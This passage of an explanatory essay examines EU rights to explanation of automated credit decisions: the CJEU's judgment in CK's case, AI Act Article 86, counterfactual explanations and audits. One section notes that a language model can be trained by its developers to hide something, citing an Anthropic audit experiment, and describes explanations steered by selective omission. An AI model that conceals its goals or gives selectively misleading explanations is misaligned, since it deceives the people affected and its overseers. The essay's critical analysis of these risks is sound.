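The CJEU, by contrast, held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. If the score it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, it must explain the difference.

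The CJEU therefore requires an explanation but not full transparency, as Esposito would like. Its standard is stricter than hers, though, because the explanation must also be true.

CK has a right to a true explanation, but it is less clear how she could find out whether the one she gets is true. The court did not adopt the expert's list. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. CK may therefore need an official to check the explanation for her. An Austrian rule that generally denied customers access when trade secrets were involved conflicts with the GDPR.

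The case also shows how splitting a decision between two companies can leave neither responsible for it. Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score, and the phone operator refused the contract. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU had largely closed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

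### Article 86 and the abandoned liability law

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them, so the bank can't send the applicant to the developer.

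The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include assessing people's credit. It could be hard to give an honest account of the system's role if managers don't know what that role is, as happened with the Dutch crime map.

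Whether Article 86 already applies is debatable. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original starting date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments came into force six days earlier and, according to National Law Review, postpone the duties for credit assessment and similar uses to 2 December 2027. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* adds that the Act's general starting date hasn't changed.

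On the most natural reading, people have therefore had this right since August 2026. A bank could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027. A court may have to decide. The GDPR already protects applicants refused by a fully automated system, so the question matters more when a loan officer makes the final decision.

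Esposito had also supported her argument with a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, but it never passed. Victims of an opaque system can rarely show in detail how it harmed them, so the directive would have let courts presume the causal link under certain conditions. Esposito took this to mean that lawmakers were giving up on transparency and "in practice, requiring convincing explanations" from companies.

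The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop its AI liability proposal. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

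Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes that a companion law on defective products did pass. That law covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it doesn't help someone who was refused a loan, though she could still seek compensation under the GDPR. The withdrawal doesn't refute Esposito's theory of communication, but the main European authority on explaining automated decisions is now the judgment in CK's case, which requires more than a convincing explanation.

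### The smallest change that would have helped

The CJEU suggested that a credit scoring company might explain a result well enough by telling the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this approach in 2017. They called it counterfactual explanation, which means finding the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision.

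If x is the application and x′ is an altered version, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − 0.50)² + d(x, x′).

f(x′) is the score of the altered application, so the first term penalises missing the bank's threshold of 0.50. The second term, d, measures how much the application has changed. Raising λ forces the search to get closer to the threshold.

A program can do this without access to the network's internals, by submitting altered applications and reading the scores. The method therefore works for any model and reveals little about the formula. It also gives the applicant information she can act on, for example that 6,000 less debt would have been enough.

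But someone has to decide what counts as a small change. Suppose the applicant earns 4,000 a year less than the average applicant, and would have scored exactly 0.50 with an average income and her present debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, because a change of 1,000 in income isn't equivalent to a change of 1,000 in debt. In this example, income typically varies by 8,000 and debt by 15,000.

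| Change | New score | Size in money | Size relative to typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls by 6,000 | 0.51 | 6,000 | 0.40 |
| Income rises by 4,000 | 0.50 | 4,000 | 0.50 |

The rise in income is the smaller change when measured in money, but the fall in debt is smaller relative to how much each typically varies. Both explanations are true and would pass the counterfactual test. The bank could send her either one and truthfully say it had found the smallest change.

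### When explainer and explainee want different things

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg think this freedom makes explanations unreliable whenever the two sides have opposed interests. In a summary of their work in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022) contrast cooperative and adversarial situations. In a cooperative situation such as cancer diagnosis, the programmer, doctor and patient all want a program that detects cancer early, and they all benefit from a good explanation of its diagnosis. A loan application is adversarial, because the applicant wants a cheap loan and the bank wants profit.

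One argument starts from the fact that a complex model's decision usually has many plausible explanations. The explanation produced depends on the training data, the exact shape of the model and the explanation method, and attribution methods often give conflicting results. The developer chooses all of these and has no incentive to give explanations that raise doubts about the system. A developer can therefore pick an explanation that sounds reasonable and leaves the customer nothing to contest.

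The bank could do this to the refused applicant without saying anything false. Suppose it worries that customers will object to the extra 0.03 she lost for having both a low income and a high debt. It can mention only the debt in its letter to her. She may then spend a year paying off the debt and never ask whether the bank should penalise people twice for being poor.

Raidl and colleagues also doubt that anyone can test such explanations for correctness. They say a test can at best show that the explanation is consistent with the prediction, and that more sophisticated deceptions will go undetected. That is too pessimistic about individual claims, since anyone with access to the network can check whether 6,000 less debt would have raised the score to 0.51. But they are right about the selection of claims, because testing the claims in the letter can't reveal what the bank left out.

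The applicant can recover some control if she can submit altered versions of her application and see the scores, because the bank then no longer decides which comparison she gets. The bank would probably object that people could use this to game the system or copy the model, so it might limit the number of tries. Regulators could also choose the explanation method in advance, so that a bank can't change methods when a refusal looks embarrassing.

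### Whether self-explanation removes the choice

Even if a language model made the decision and then explained it, the bank could still steer the explanation in its own favor. No employee would select the reasons, but the bank or its supplier would choose the model's training and instructions, and how much of its output to show.

The bank could keep a customer's age out of every letter, even if the model had used it, by instructing the model to mention only things customers can change. That instruction sounds considerate, and every letter might still be accurate. An employee could also keep asking until the model produced a harmless explanation, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

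Having a model explain itself therefore mostly moves the choice to an earlier stage, where a customer is less likely to notice it. Asking the model more questions may not help her if its developers have trained it to hide something, as Anthropic's researchers did for their audit experiment. An inspector who could read the instructions, rerun the model and compare the results with thousands of letters would have a much better chance of finding it.

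A self-explaining model could still reduce the bank's freedom if the bank had to register the model and its instructions beforehand and keep the first explanation the model produced. The bank could not then invent a different explanation after a customer complained. It would also need to take responsibility for the model's explanation, because a model can't pay compensation or lose its job, and both the GDPR and Article 86 place the duty to explain on an organisation.

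### Explanations that are too precise for the law

Esposito (2021) has a quite different worry about machines in law. In *Transparency versus explanation*, she argues that they may explain "too much, and too precisely". She mainly means programs that find the relevant rules, apply them to a case and set out their reasoning, as a judge or lawyer would.

Esposito's argument depends on the value of ambiguity. Laws are fixed texts, but every case is different, so lawyers have to interpret the law. She follows Hildebrandt in treating this freedom of interpretation as a foundation of the rule of law, because it lets courts reason independently of whoever holds power. The legal reasons in a judgment usually allow more than one reasonable reading, so the losing side can challenge the judgment by offering a different one.

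According to Esposito, a program doesn't interpret anything. Its explanation describes a series of formal steps, so a lawyer can look for a mistake in the steps but can't argue that the program should have understood the law differently. She fears that arguments about interpretation could lose their place in law.

If a loan officer writes in a refusal letter that the applicant's debts are "excessive in her circumstances", her lawyer can argue that her circumstances include the better-paid job she starts next week. But if the letter gives only her score of 0.42 and the required score of 0.50, the lawyer seems able to dispute only the arithmetic.

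But the score doesn't show whether the bank acted reasonably. Her lawyer can accept every figure in the letter and still argue that a reasonable lender would have considered the new job. Precise figures may even help the lawyer, who can't challenge the extra 0.03 without knowing about it. Esposito's worry is more serious if people come to treat the calculation as the justification, or if a program takes over the court's own reasoning. The program's developers have to turn a legal term like "reasonable" into something a computer can calculate, which settles a question that lawyers would otherwise have argued about.

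Language models have weakened one part of her argument. In 2021 she thought machines would struggle to produce ambiguous legal explanations, but current models can easily write "excessive in her circumstances". Her point that it makes no sense to ask what an algorithm meant still has some force. A loan officer can tell the applicant which circumstances he had in mind. A model can also generate an answer, but that answer may have little connection to its original explanation.

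### Human review, outside audits and the right to contest

Human review is the quickest remedy for an individual applicant. A reviewer who knows about her new job can overturn the refusal the same day. But a reviewer who sees only the score and a fluent explanation may agree with both, as people in the experiments on overreliance often did. To be useful, the reviewer needs information that the network didn't have, enough time to consider it, and permission to disagree.

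Adding a human reviewer can weaken an applicant's rights. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing, so a bank might have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and claim that the rules no longer apply. The SCHUFA ruling makes that claim harder to defend when another company supplies a score that the bank relies on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover the decision even if a person had really reviewed it, which is one reason its starting date matters.

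Outside audits can find problems that no single applicant could see. By comparing ten thousand decisions, an auditor can show that a bank approves fewer women than men with the same finances. Raidl and colleagues favour testing AI systems over relying on explanations, though they say that society must first agree on what it expects from a system. Measuring a difference in approval rates doesn't determine how large a difference is acceptable.

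To look for some kinds of discrimination, an auditor also needs sensitive information, such as people's ethnic origin, which a bank may not have. The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. According to the text published as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies that develop or use high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do. They must delete the data afterwards and must not give other parties access to it. This seems to let a bank check itself but not share the data with an outside auditor. The auditor might have to send the bank a test to run and trust the result, or find the information elsewhere.

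The right to contest a decision lets the applicant start the process herself and force the bank to reply. Someone who brings a private claim normally has to prove it, which is difficult when the other side holds all the evidence. Hildebrandt argues that the GDPR reverses this burden, because a company that processes personal data must show that it had lawful grounds.

She also thinks adversarial proceedings are good at exposing technical errors. When American prosecutors began using DNA evidence, the databases contained mainly samples from white Americans, which led to mistaken matches for African Americans. Defendants' challenges at trial exposed the problem and brought population genetics into the assessment of DNA evidence. The defendants had a strong reason to look for faults that the people running the databases had missed.

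Most people, however, won't spend years in court over a loan or a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK the information she was owed. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

A data protection authority could spare them much of this effort. It can already demand all the information it needs from a company, including trade secrets. If one customer showed that a bank had sent her a false explanation, the authority could rerun the bank's network on thousands of other refusals and compare the results with the letters the bank sent. The bank would then have to answer for the explanations it gives everyone, including people who never complained.
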